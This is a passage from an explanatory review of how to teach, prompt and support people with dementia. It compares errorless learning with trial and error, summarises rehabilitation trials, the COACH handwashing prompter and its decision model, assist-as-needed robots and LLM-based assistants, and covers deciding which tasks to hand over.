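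People did better overall after errorless learning (p = 0.012). The largest effect was in people with mild to moderate dementia at the delayed test, where the two methods differed by 1.61 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person taught without errors would have beaten about 95% of those taught by trial and error. The true effect is probably smaller, because this was the largest of several effects and came from a group of only 20 people.

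The REDALI-DEM trial was much bigger and used tasks that people wanted to do at home. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues randomly assigned 161 people with Alzheimer's disease or mixed dementia to errorless learning (81) or trial and error (80). Their MMSE scores averaged about 20. Each person and a therapist chose two tasks that the person could no longer do independently, such as making a phone call, finding a television programme or writing a shopping list. Participants had nine one-hour sessions at home over eight weeks, spending half an hour on each task.

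In the trial-and-error group, the therapist let the person try for the first ten minutes and stepped in only if they became frustrated. After that, the therapist could help in stages, first with open questions, then with a reminder of the goal and what the person had already done, and finally with clear instructions.

Raters who didn't know which method each person had used scored videos of the tasks from 1 to 7, where 7 meant doing the task exactly as taught:

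| | Before | Week 11 | Week 16 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, errorless | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| First task, trial and error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Second task, errorless | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Second task, trial and error | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Both groups improved, and errorless learning was no more effective than trial and error. At week 16, the main test, the errorless group scored 0.3 points higher on the first task (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.9) and 0.1 points lower on the second. Some of the gain had faded by week 26, even though everyone was offered two refresher sessions in weeks 19 and 20. Neither group showed more initiative in other daily activities or needed less help with them.

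The result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for errorless learning. The errorless group started lower on both tasks and gained about twice as much by week 16 (1.4 and 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.5). But Voigt-Radloff and colleagues still found no significant difference after accounting for starting scores, and groups that start low often rise partly by chance. The groups also practised somewhat different tasks. For example, 11 people in the errorless group learned to play a DVD, but only one in the other group did.

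The trial had no untaught group either, so it can't show exactly how much the teaching helped. But people with dementia don't usually get better at a task over four months, so the teaching probably did some good.

The two studies probably disagree for several reasons. Kessels and Olde Hensken used a new task, so people had no old routine to compete with their mistakes. Someone who has made phone calls for sixty years may find the right action more familiar than a recent mistake. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues suggest that everyday tasks use procedural memory anyway, and that both of their methods were structured, with a therapist who gave feedback and kept the person engaged. Their trial-and-error group therefore had much more support than someone struggling alone. The trial also tested people weeks after the main training, and they could have made many mistakes on their own between the weekly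 sessions.

### Working on goals the person chooses

Cognitive rehabilitation is broader than either teaching method. A therapist helps the person choose everyday goals, works out which parts of a task are too hard for them, and tries to make those parts manageable. This may involve relearning a skill, using a memory aid or rearranging a cupboard.

The largest trial of this approach to use goal ratings is GREAT, which Clare, Kudlicka and colleagues (2019) report in *Individual goal‐oriented cognitive rehabilitation to improve everyday functioning*. They randomly assigned 475 people with mild to moderate dementia in England and Wales to usual treatment alone or usual treatment plus cognitive rehabilitation. The rehabilitation group had ten weekly sessions at home and then four more over six months. Everyone chose up to three goals and rated how well they were doing at each from 0 to 10.

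| Average rating of own goals | Start | 3 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive rehabilitation | 3.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Usual treatment | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

After adjustment, the difference at three months was 1.58 points (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.90), or 0.81 of a standard deviation (the trial's abstract gives 0.97). Relatives and other supporters reported a similar benefit. Clare and colleagues count an improvement of two points on a goal as clinically significant. The average difference is smaller, but it includes goals that the therapists never worked on. On the 71% of goals they did work on, people's ratings rose by 2.84 points.

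The gains did not spread to quality of life, mood, confidence or cognition. The trial did not measure general everyday function, so it can't show whether people got better at other tasks. The participants and their relatives also knew who had received therapy, which could have made their ratings more generous. And because therapists could use aids, a better rating doesn't mean the person regained a skill. For example, a man who now takes his tablets because of a note on the kettle has met his goal, but his unaided ability may be the same as before.

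*Cognitive rehabilitation for people with mild to moderate dementia* (Kudlicka, Martyr and colleagues, 2023), the latest Cochrane review, includes six trials with 1,702 people, though one large trial dominates the results. At the end of treatment, people's ratings of their goals were 1.46 standard deviations better than with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.66, from three trials with 501 people). The difference was the same 3 to 12 months later. The review focused on activities that therapists had targeted, which may be why its estimate is higher than GREAT's.

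General function did not improve. In three trials with 673 people, the effect was negligible at the end of treatment and small and negative 3 to 12 months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of cognitive rehabilitation*, a summary for the public, says more mildly that there may be no difference in how people manage other tasks. In one earlier large trial, however, people who had cognitive rehabilitation declined less in function over 24 months, and their move into care homes was delayed by about six months, according to Clare and colleagues, though the report described the therapy poorly.

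Ruth should therefore practise the tasks that matter to her. There is little reason to expect that learning to phone her sister will make her better at making tea.

### Trying first or stepping in first

Least-to-most prompting lets the person try before anyone helps, while errorless learning gives help before the person tries. The trial-and-error method in the REDALI-DEM study was much like a slow version of least-to-most prompting, so the study is some evidence that either approach can work for familiar tasks in mild to moderate dementia.

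The case for making learners work to recall answers comes mainly from memory research in healthy people. Middleton and Schwartz, in *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, describe an experiment in which people studied word definitions and then tested themselves three times. When the tests came back to back, people did better during practice but remembered only 19% two days later, compared with 60% when five other items came between tests. If a teacher always supplies the answer, the learner misses this practice at retrieving it.

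Middleton and Schwartz also argue that many early experiments made guessing look worse than it is. Researchers pushed people to guess several times and, if someone guessed correctly, changed the answer to make the guess wrong. Page and colleagues did this too, though a sensible therapist would not. People with milder memory problems often learn just as well when they make mistakes, and Roberts found no significant advantage for errorless learning when 11 people with mild cognitive impairment learned word lists. In a 2011 study of people with brain injury or dementia, practising recall at lengthening intervals worked better than standard errorless learning.

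The case for preventing mistakes is strongest for people who can't remember being corrected. Roberts also pooled studies of 110 people, most of whom had dementia, and found that errorless learning had an average advantage of 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). But six of the studies had results that were not statistically significant, and Roberts looked at memory soon after learning, when the benefit of effort is least likely to show. Mistakes can also be upsetting, though the two groups in REDALI-DEM were equally satisfied.

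A teacher can give a cue so strong that the person nearly always finds the right answer, which keeps much of the benefit of effort without many mistakes. In one experiment, researchers asked for a five-letter word beginning with BR that means a food made from flour and yeast. People with memory problems learned more this way than when they were told "bread". *Proper name anomia in people with Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of research on learning names, describes a similar result in 20 people with Alzheimer's disease who were relearning the names of famous faces. The useful kind of effort seems to be remembering with help rather than guessing.

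### Choosing between them

The evidence suggests checking four things in this order, although no trial described here tested the whole sequence:

1. **Hazard.** If a mistake could scald someone, cause an overdose or lose a lot of money, prevent it, whatever the person's stage of illness.
2. **Aim.** To find out what the person can still do, let them try. An errorless session would hide it. If the aim is to teach, consider the task next.
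3. **Task.** If the person has done it for years, let them try first and use least-to-most prompting, because their first move is likely to be right. If the task is new or has changed, consider their memory.
4. **Severity of memory loss.** If the person can remember a correction ten minutes later, let them try and correct them immediately. If they can't, show them first and then lengthen the intervals.

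Whether a person remembers corrections is probably a better guide to which method to use than their MMSE score. Kessels and Olde Hensken found that errorless learning helped most in mild to moderate dementia, not severe dementia, so its benefit doesn't simply grow as the illness gets worse. Someone with very severe dementia may learn little by either method.

Alan can also use different methods for different steps. Ruth might fill her new kettle without help but twice reach for the lid when she means to press the switch. For the next few days, he could show her the switch before she reaches for anything and let her do the rest herself.

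### Asking someone with amnesia to guess

An AI tutor's habit of asking questions instead of giving answers may help a student, but it could harm someone with amnesia. Suppose Ruth's memory gets much worse and she asks an assistant where her tablets are. It replies, "Where do you think you left them?" She guesses the bathroom cabinet and then the bedside drawer, and the assistant tells her both are wrong. The next day she may have forgotten the conversation, but those two wrong places may come to mind more easily than before.

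If the tablets always stay in the same place, the assistant should tell her, "Your tablets are in the blue box by the kettle." It can then ask her to say where they are and go to the box, and ask again after a short wait. When teaching a fact like this, it should avoid multiple-choice questions, because they show her wrong answers.

The location of things that move, such as her glasses, isn't worth teaching because it may be different tomorrow. The assistant should just tell her where they are. If it doesn't know, it should say so and offer to ask Alan, because a confident wrong suggestion might stick in her memory too.

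Assistants can still sometimes ask questions. The question about the drawer helped the man Meng and colleagues interviewed because it gave him a strong cue and he could still remember the answer. For someone with mild impairment, an assistant could start with a cue like that and give the answer straight away if the cue fails. If the person keeps giving the same wrong answer, the assistant should give the right one without asking first.

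The person also has to learn to use the assistant itself, which is usually a new task. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a person with severe amnesia who learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid better by errorless learning than by trial and error. That is only one case, but it is a good reason for Alan to sit beside Ruth the first few times she uses a new device rather than leave her to explore the menus alone.

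## How automated systems decide when to prompt

Alan knows Ruth well enough to tell whether she is stuck or just slow. A device has to infer this from a camera, a microphone or a sensor on a cupboard door. It can make a mistake by prompting someone who was managing, or by staying silent when someone at the sink doesn't know what to do next.

### The loop

A prompter that watches the person goes through the same cycle again and again:

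1. Sense. A camera shows that Ruth's hands are near the tap.
2. Estimate. The software works out which step she has probably reached and how likely she is to do the next one alone.
3. Choose. It waits, gives a prompt or calls someone.
4. Update. Whatever Ruth does next, including nothing, changes the estimate.

COACH, the handwashing system from Toronto, runs this cycle with one ceiling camera. Software tracks the person's hands and the towel, and uses their positions to estimate how far the person has got. A lookup table then gives the best action for that estimate: wait, give a weaker spoken prompt, give a stronger one, add a video demonstration, or call the carer. Nobody has to press a button, because Mihailidis and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect that of people with Alzheimer's disease or of overworked carers.

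Earlier versions were cruder. In the first, the person wore a patterned wristband that the camera could follow, and each step had only one recorded prompt. The second had three strengths of prompt, but its decision model, unlike the third version's, assumed that everything relevant was visible.

### Deciding without being sure

The third version uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions under uncertainty. "Decision process" means the system picks one action after another and each outcome has a value. "Markov" means the future depends only on the present state, so the system doesn't have to keep the whole history. "Partially observable" means some of that state is hidden. A camera may show Ruth touching the tap but not whether the water is running, and it can't show whether she has forgotten what she came to do.

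The system gives each possible state a probability and revises these probabilities as it gets new information. In an invented example, Ruth has filled the kettle, and her past mornings suggest an 80% chance that she will switch it on by herself. She then stands still for ten seconds. She stands still that long on 30% of the mornings when she goes on to manage alone, and on 90% of the mornings when she is stuck. Out of 100 mornings, she would therefore stand still and then manage alone on 24 (30% of 80), and stand still and be stuck on 18 (90% of 20). The chance that she will manage alone is now 24 out of 42, or 57%.

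If she had reached for the switch instead, the chance that this was a good morning would have gone up. Say she reaches for it on 60% of the good mornings and 10% of the bad ones. That makes 48 good mornings and 2 bad ones, so the new chance is 48 out of 50, or 0.96.

The hidden state can also include traits of the person. COACH estimated how responsive each person was, which could change from day to day, and how severe their dementia was, which it carried over from one session to the next. It used both estimates to choose how detailed a prompt to give. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* argues that a prompter has to plan a sequence of decisions in this way to suit individual needs and preferences. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* describes the technical details of COACH's model.

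### When waiting is better than prompting

The designer also has to decide how good or bad each outcome is, because probabilities alone don't determine whether the system should prompt. Suppose the designer assigns 10 points if Ruth switches on the kettle unaided and 6 if she does it after a prompt. Each prompt subtracts 1 point because it interrupts her, and a stall subtracts 4.

If prompts always work, a prompt is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If p is the chance that Ruth will manage alone, waiting is worth 10p − 4(1 − p). Waiting is therefore better when

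10p − 4(1 − p) > 5,

which means that p must be above about 0.64. At first, when p is 0.8, the assistant should wait. After ten seconds of stillness, p is 0.57 and it should prompt.

Now suppose Ruth has finished cooking and the next step is to turn off the hob. A stall now scores −40 instead of −4. Waiting is better only when 10p − 40(1 − p) is more than 5, so p must be above 0.9. The chance that Ruth will manage alone is still 0.8, so the assistant should prompt immediately.

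The result depends heavily on how much extra credit the designer gives for a step done unaided. If a prompted step is also worth 10, a prompt for the kettle is worth 9, and waiting is better only when p is above 0.93. An assistant designed only to get tasks finished would therefore talk Ruth through most of the steps she could have done alone, and she could come to depend on its prompts without anyone intending it.

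In practice, prompts often fail, so the system needs a third option, which is to call Alan. Suppose a prompt works 60% of the time and Ruth stalls otherwise. Prompting her is then worth 1 for the kettle and −13.4 for the hob. Suppose also that calling Alan is worth 0 overall, because he gets the step done but has to stop what he is doing. The assistant should still prompt Ruth about the kettle before it calls him. For the hob, it should call him unless p, the probability that a prompt works, is above 0.8.

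These calculations treat each choice as final, but a real system can wait now and prompt in five seconds. For a harmless step, this makes waiting a better option than the calculations suggest, because a short pause has little downside and gives the system more evidence about whether Ruth is stuck. A POMDP accounts for these later choices, but someone still has to choose the values.

### The COACH trial

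Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH in a washroom at a long-term care home. Eight people started the trial and six finished, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands there once every weekday for eight weeks.

For the first two weeks, a carer helped as she normally would. For the next two, COACH did the prompting while she watched from the hallway, and she stepped in only if the system called her or she saw a problem. The researchers then repeated both phases. The averages for the five people with moderate dementia were:

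| Phase | Steps done without the carer's help (out of 5) | Carer interactions per session |
|---|---|---|
| Carer, weeks 1–2 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| COACH, weeks 3–4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Carer, weeks 5–6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| COACH, weeks 7–8 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

Overall, people completed 11% more steps without the carer's help when they had COACH, and needed about 60% fewer interactions with her. Both measures worsened when the researchers removed the system and improved when they brought it back, so the gains probably came from COACH rather than practice.

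Nearly all of the drop in carer interactions came from two of the five people. Two others had hardly needed the carer to begin with. The fifth, a woman of 89, regularly left out the soap. When COACH prompted her to use it, she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to," and she responded only when the carer asked. Yet according to her scores, she did all five steps without the carer in the COACH phases, which is puzzling.

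The woman with severe dementia completed an average of 1.3 steps without the carer when she had COACH, up from 0.4, but she needed about 15 interactions per session with or without it. She completed a step after only 5 of COACH's 73 correct prompts.

A step counted as independent if no human helped, even if COACH had prompted it, so the trial doesn't show that people could wash their hands unprompted. The third phase, when COACH was withdrawn, does offer a small test of whether its prompts eroded ability. After two weeks with COACH, people did slightly more steps without the carer than they had at the start (4.5 compared with 4.3), so there is no sign of erosion. But this is only five people and two weeks, and COACH never did the task for them. The carer was also prompting as usual in the third phase, so nobody measured what people could do with no help at all.

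Some of the benefit may have come from waiting before helping. The five people completed about 46 more steps without the carer's help over 20 sessions each with COACH than over the same number of sessions without it. Only 25 steps directly followed a correct prompt from COACH. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that people sometimes resumed the task after pausing for a few seconds, longer than most carers would wait. In the sessions without COACH, the carer may have been helping with steps that people were about to do anyway.

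#### Wrong prompts and missed ones

Researchers also watched the videos to check whether COACH prompted at the right times. Their counts cover all six people:

| | COACH prompted | COACH stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| The person had made an error or was stuck | 147 | 18 |
| The person was doing fine | 152 | 433 |

COACH failed to prompt on 11% of the occasions when someone needed help, and it prompted on 26% of the occasions when nobody did. Because people did not need help most of the time, just over half of all its prompts were unnecessary.

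Most of these (107 of 152) told people to use the soap, and 59 of those came after they had finished washing. This happened because COACH's designers had made its estimate of a person's progress drift slowly back towards the start of the task, in case it had wrongly classed them as done. If someone took a long time to dry their hands, the estimate drifted far enough to restart the task. The designers planned to fix this by having the system end the guidance and call the carer once it calculated a high enough probability that the person's hands were clean and dry.

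False alarms confused and irritated people. One woman would often ask what she had done, and then tell COACH to "Shut up". People who obeyed a wrong prompt often had to repeat steps, made more mistakes and usually ended up needing the carer's help. Misses were less annoying, but after a miss people usually couldn't finish alone, even if COACH later gave the right prompt.

Only 20% of the correct prompts led the person to complete the step. Excluding the woman with severe dementia, the figure was about a third, and for the most responsive person it was 60%. MMSE scores were a poor predictor of who would benefit. The man with the highest score completed fewer steps alone than anyone else with moderate dementia, but he responded well to prompts.

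Part of the problem was that COACH waited a fixed time before prompting. This suited people who had paused but not people who were doing the wrong thing, some of whom did several steps in the wrong order before it corrected them. An assistant should probably wait longer when someone has paused than when they are doing something wrong. Cannings and colleagues report that the developers of a later version found it worked much better when people could talk to it than when it relied on a camera to detect finished steps.

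### Help that fades unless errors bring it back

COACH decides what to do from moment to moment. An assistant also has to decide whether to give less help this month than last month, and the most precise rule for this comes from robots that help people relearn movements after a stroke or spinal injury. Therapists call the principle "assist-as-needed". In simplified form, the robot's rule is:

help on the next attempt = f × help on this attempt + g × error on this attempt

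The forgetting factor, f, is less than 1, so help fades if the person makes no errors. With f at 0.7, 10 units of help become 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. If the person makes a large error, the second term increases the help again, and g sets how strongly.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind by finding the robot behaviour that minimizes a weighted sum of the person's squared error and the robot's squared force. Giving the force more weight makes the robot help less and allow more error. They tested the rule on ten people with no impairment, who walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed their left leg upward in mid-step. The participants learned to resist the push, and with the robot's help they made only small errors while learning.

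At first, the help never faded completely because the robot treated the small, ordinary variation in everyone's steps as error. When the researchers made it ignore errors within each person's normal range, the help faded to zero.

The speed of fading also mattered. People ease off too, and earlier measurements suggested that a person who makes no errors keeps about 76% of their effort from one step to the next. For four participants, the researchers set the robot to keep 90% of its help, so it eased off more slowly than they did. The robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for these participants, who learned much less about how to resist it themselves.

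Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this easing off "slacking", an automatic, slow reduction in effort when errors are small. It also happens in patients. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an experiment in which stroke survivors let a robot do most of the work of lifting their arm. Adding a forgetting factor got them to try harder, with only slightly more error.

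Slacking may also affect recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more made smaller gains, though patients with less capacity to recover might also slack more. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One used an early walking robot that did little to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved people's wrists while they stayed passive.

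These studies covered limb movement in people who were healthy or recovering from an injury, so they are only an analogy for helping someone with dementia make tea. Still, the rule is easy to adapt. An assistant could record which prompt Ruth usually needs at each step and start with one that is a level weaker. If she usually needs someone to name the switch, it would first ask only what comes next. If she stalls, it would return to the stronger prompt. If she manages, the weaker prompt would become her new level after a few good days. Like the robot, the assistant should ignore ordinary variation.

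Unlike least-to-most prompting, which starts from the weakest prompt every time, this assistant remembers the level of prompt Ruth usually needs and starts there. That spares her several prompts that have not worked for her, but it gives her fewer chances to show that she can manage with less help, so it would make sense to go back to the weakest prompt now and then.

A stroke patient may eventually need no help, whereas Ruth will probably need more as her illness advances. The rule allows for this by giving more help when errors increase. But it relies on letting some errors happen, so it is unsuitable for using a hob or taking tablets, where a single mistake could do serious harm. The help can also slow learning. Emken and colleagues point out that people adapt more slowly with the robot's help than without it, and that it may be better to help less when mistakes are harmless.

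*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that helps people with dementia manage their medication. The robot is meant to give the least support that works and to adjust it as the person's abilities fluctuate. The researchers measure whether people complete the task, how long they take and how many interactions they need. These measures don't show what people could do without the robot. The researchers also suggest that such support may slow cognitive decline and the disease itself, but the evidence for that is very weak.

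### Tests with people who have dementia

A prompter doesn't necessarily need a complicated model. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* describes the equipment used in several of the studies where recorded speech helped people with everyday tasks: a light beam, which the person broke when reaching for an object, and a Walkman that played the instructions. A beam can detect only one kind of event, but there is little doubt about when that event has happened. For a task with a fixed order, such as making coffee, that may be more useful than a camera system that has to infer what the person is doing.

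The evidence on whether prompts should use sound or video is mixed. One study in the same review found that video worked better than audio, while Boyd and colleagues found that audio worked better for putting a card in an envelope. Most people who used COACH watched its videos to the end, whether or not they then did the step. Cannings and colleagues found that a plain tone kept people's attention on a longer task as well as a tone with a spoken instruction did. They concluded that using such technology without help may be a challenging goal for people with dementia.

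#### Tablets at home

A tablet can avoid the problem of when to prompt by letting the person ask for the next step. In *A preliminary evaluation of a client-centred prompting tool for supporting everyday activities*, Harris, Boyd and colleagues (2021) gave such a prompter to people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers, who were often their spouses. Each pair used it at home, with a manual but no training. The carer chose a task, broke it into steps, and loaded them as text, photographs or recorded speech. Common tasks were using the television remote control, making a sandwich and remembering to take the keys.

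Three of the 14 couples withdrew before they started. The other 11 all loaded a task within the four weeks, and in 8 of those couples, the person with dementia followed at least one step alone. The people with dementia had set 22 goals between them and fully met 14.

This shows that some families can set up a prompter by themselves, but not that it improves people's abilities. There was no comparison group, and following one step is an easy standard to meet. Several of the goals were about the prompter itself, such as feeling confident using it. A tablet that gives prompts only after someone presses a button doesn't help a person who forgets it is there.

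#### Smart homes

Smart homes have sensors in several rooms. Mihailidis and colleagues describe three early systems. Autominder scheduled reminders around the person's day, including their favourite television programmes, and did not remind them to do things they had already done. The Gator Tech Smart House could show medication reminders on the bathroom mirror. Archipel used tags to detect which objects a person had picked up while cooking, then guided them with sound, video or a light. It adjusted its prompts to a preset level of impairment, whereas COACH estimated the level itself.

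There is little evidence on how well such systems work over months of ordinary life. Cannings and colleagues describe a pilot of eWare, which linked household sensors to a small talking robot called Tessa. Nine people with dementia, each paired with a carer, used it for six months. The results were promising, but the carers got little relief. Cannings and colleagues also cite a review of 30 studies of prompting systems that could not reach general conclusions because many of the studies were very small and had no comparison group.

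#### The ATTILA trial

The largest relevant trial, ATTILA, tested whole packages of home technology (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*). Researchers randomly assigned 495 people in England with dementia or suspected dementia to receive either all the devices that a needs assessment recommended or a restricted package, which could include only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

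The full package didn't clearly keep people at home for longer. After adjustment for how well they managed everyday activities at the start, people who had it moved into care at 0.84 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12). They rated their quality of life lower than the others did after one and two years. That result is uncertain, because many ratings were missing and carers' ratings on their behalf showed no such difference.

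ATTILA provides little evidence about prompting because only 18% of the devices in the full packages were reminders or prompters, and the equipment often didn't match the needs identified at assessment. Howard and colleagues say this reflects normal practice in England, so the trial is better evidence about how services provide technology than about what a well-chosen prompter could do.

The reasons people moved into care are more suggestive. Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage everyday activities (14 compared with 29), but more moved because of worries about safety (12 compared with 4). These numbers are small, and the differences could be due to chance. Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made people more aware of dangers. An assistant that calls Alan every time Ruth hesitates could similarly make her seem less safe than she did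 before anyone counted her hesitations.

#### A talking robot

Newer conversational systems have been tested with only small groups of patients. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) tested a home robot with five people with dementia. The participants enjoyed using it, but its speech recognition often failed to recognize what they said. The robot led mental exercises and didn't prompt everyday tasks. The same fault would be worse in a system that prompts tasks, because it will repeat a prompt if it doesn't recognize the reply "I've done that."

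### Language models and simulated patients

A language model can make prompts much more flexible than COACH's recordings. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) combines a language model with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. The language model receives the task, the conversation so far, what the person has just done and a level of help from 0 to 3, then writes what a carer might say. At level 0 it only states the task, at level 1 it encourages the person ("Keep at it"), at level 2 it asks a question ("Is there anything missing?") and at level 3 it gives an instruction ("Check the recipe again").

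Giving the language model a fixed level is a sensible precaution, because if it chose for itself, it might always give the full instruction, which looks most helpful. But even level 3 is vague for someone with dementia. "Check the recipe again" leaves the person to find the recipe, find their place and notice what is wrong.

Software that learns by trial and error needs many attempts, and it would be wrong to try out bad prompts on people with dementia, so researchers do some of this work with simulated patients. Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, had a language model play someone with early, middle or late Alzheimer's disease during tasks such as dressing or bathing. Fourteen experts in dementia care played the carer and rated the realism of 112 replies. They found the replies moderately to highly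 plausible, but the replies sometimes did not fit the task or the setting, such as a care home.

A simulated patient used to test a prompter must stall, recover and refuse about as often as real people do, which the experts' ratings did not measure. Each reply could be believable even if the simulated patient followed prompts far more often than a real one would. Only 20% of COACH's correct prompts led to a completed step. If a simulated patient complied 80% of the time, software that learned from it would prompt too readily and call the carer too late.

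*MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) shows how artificial data can mislead. MEMOR-E is a robot dog with a tablet on its head that gives reminders and guides people through routines. To adapt it to each person, the researchers trained software to recognize Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of people doing language tests. The software was right 79% of the time on the one test where both the patients and the healthy speakers were real. It was right 100% of the time on three others, where a language model had written the healthy answers. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to quirks of the artificial data. They also tested the system's summaries of memory errors on fictional patients, which doesn't show whether its reminders help anyone.

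Simulation is still useful for finding faults before a trial. Simulating a person who dried their hands slowly could have revealed that COACH would repeat its prompt to use soap, without subjecting anyone to the error. But to find out whether people will follow a correct prompt, researchers have to test it with people who have dementia.

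## Choosing which tasks the assistant does, shares or leaves

Even a well-timed prompt is a nuisance to someone who would rather not do the task. Peter might be glad to keep paying his bills with a few reminders, or he might want to stop after fifty years of paperwork. So before an assistant works out when to prompt him, he and the people around him have to choose which tasks he should still do. For some tasks, it is best to let the assistant take over.

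### The case for taking over

Margret Baltes, whose team watched nursing home staff support dependence, also helped to develop a theory of why giving some things up can be wise. Baltes and Carstensen (1996), in *The Process of Successful Ageing*, call it selective optimisation with compensation. It has three parts:

- Selection is concentrating on fewer activities or goals.
- Compensation is reaching the same goal by different means, such as a hearing aid or another person's help.
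- Optimisation is putting time and effort into doing the chosen things better.

An ageing marathon runner might enter fewer races on easier courses (selection), change shoes and warm up for longer (compensation), and follow a special diet to get fitter (optimisation).

Handing a task to someone else can be a form of compensation. Baltes and Carstensen mention a hired worker who cooks meals and a companion who does the writing. If Peter's goal is to keep his household running smoothly, an agent that pays the bills helps him do that.

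The same help can serve one goal and work against another. Suppose a woman asks for an arm to lean on as she walks to the music room. The help is sensible if she mainly wants to go on playing the piano, but she would do better to walk alone if she mainly wants to keep her muscles strong. An assistant choosing how much to help therefore has to consider both the task and what the person wants from it.

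Baltes and Carstensen cite evidence for each part of the theory but report almost no research on how the parts work together. This gap matters because the case for taking over tasks assumes that effort saved on one goes into another. Peter might spend it on chess or just watch more television. Redirecting effort also takes planning, which dementia impairs, although Baltes and Carstensen believe that even very frail people can do it. It therefore makes sense to agree what the saved effort is for before handing a task over. Baltes and Carstensen also suggest that older people often face too few demands, so the theory doesn't justify taking over everything.

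The effort a task takes can be a reason to hand it over, even when the person can still do it. *Selective Engagement of Cognitive Resources* assumes that thinking hard takes more effort and causes more tiredness as people age. Older adults respond by becoming choosier about what they put that effort into. The framework is about ordinary ageing, but if it also applies to Peter, an hour on an insurance form could leave him too tired for his afternoon chess.

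Wanting to hand over a chore is also normal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 situations in which an AI agent might act for them. People were more willing to let it take over when they trusted it or expected to save money, and less willing when they worried about losing personal fulfilment. In their written answers, they tended to want the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. The survey doesn't show what people do in practice, but it would be unfair to treat Peter's wish to be rid of his tax return as a symptom when healthy adults want the same thing.

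Sometimes nobody would do the task if the assistant didn't. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older adults with cognitive decline and their informal carers. Many of the older adults had given up some everyday tasks to spare the carer, and their quality of life had suffered. An assistant that took on such a task would not deprive them of practice. The older adults also stayed in control by choosing which carer did which task, so delegating doesn't necessarily reduce independence.

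The case for an assistant taking over is strongest for steps that exist only because of how the technology works. *AI-Care* (2026) describes a chatbot that manages calendars, reminders and to-do lists for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The paper points out that many such systems make people go through several menus to do something simple, and that the menus can be a barrier. If Ruth says "Put my sister down for Thursday" and the chatbot does the rest, she has still made the decision.

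### How users feel about being asked to take part

An assistant that does less leaves more for the person to do, and not everyone welcomes this. The interviews by Meng and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how people with cognitive impairment feel about it. Of the 45 people in the study, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers identified five ways in which the AI systems shaped what users did:

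| Mechanism | What the system does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits what it will say or how certain it sounds | A man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and it told him to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Brings in a relative or doctor before the user acts | A man couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan |
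| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asks the user to remember or reason before it gives an answer | An app asked a woman whether she had eaten, and when |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits long conversations and suggests other activities | A chatbot stopped talking and told a man to do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | Gives warnings about recording and risks, and offers settings to change | A woman's son chose which functions to turn on |

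Of these five, only cognitive engagement maintenance mainly aims to keep the user thinking. The other four mainly protect people by restricting what the system or the user can do.

Some participants spoke well of being asked to remember. The woman whose app asked about her meals said she thought more slowly now but could still remember some things. Another woman used such an app because her doctor had told her that people need to use their brains. The doctor's belief doesn't show that the app helped her.

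Others found it exhausting. A man of 60 said the questions kept coming when he was already tired, which made him not want to use the system at all. He wanted to chat with an AI like anyone else, and said this kind of care suffocated him. A woman of 66 complained that tasks she used to do by herself now involved many steps and other people. A man of 67 said "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," and objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself.

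These people all had mild impairment, but their complaints differed. The man of 60 was tired of questions, while the man of 67 resented having to get permission. The woman was using systems that asked questions, required permission and also limited her chatting time. So an assistant could still ask Peter where he last had his glasses, as long as it stops when he is tired and doesn't make him get his daughter's approval for everything.

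#### Why complaints faded as impairment got worse

Almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and autonomy, as did many people with moderate impairment. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that restricted answers would once have made him angry, but that now "this kind of limited information is just right for me." People with severe impairment made almost no complaints.

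Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of contentment. People with severe impairment may have used the systems less, expected less of them or lost the ability to object. Carers had also taken over much of the work. One said they did the clicking and the man they cared for just followed.

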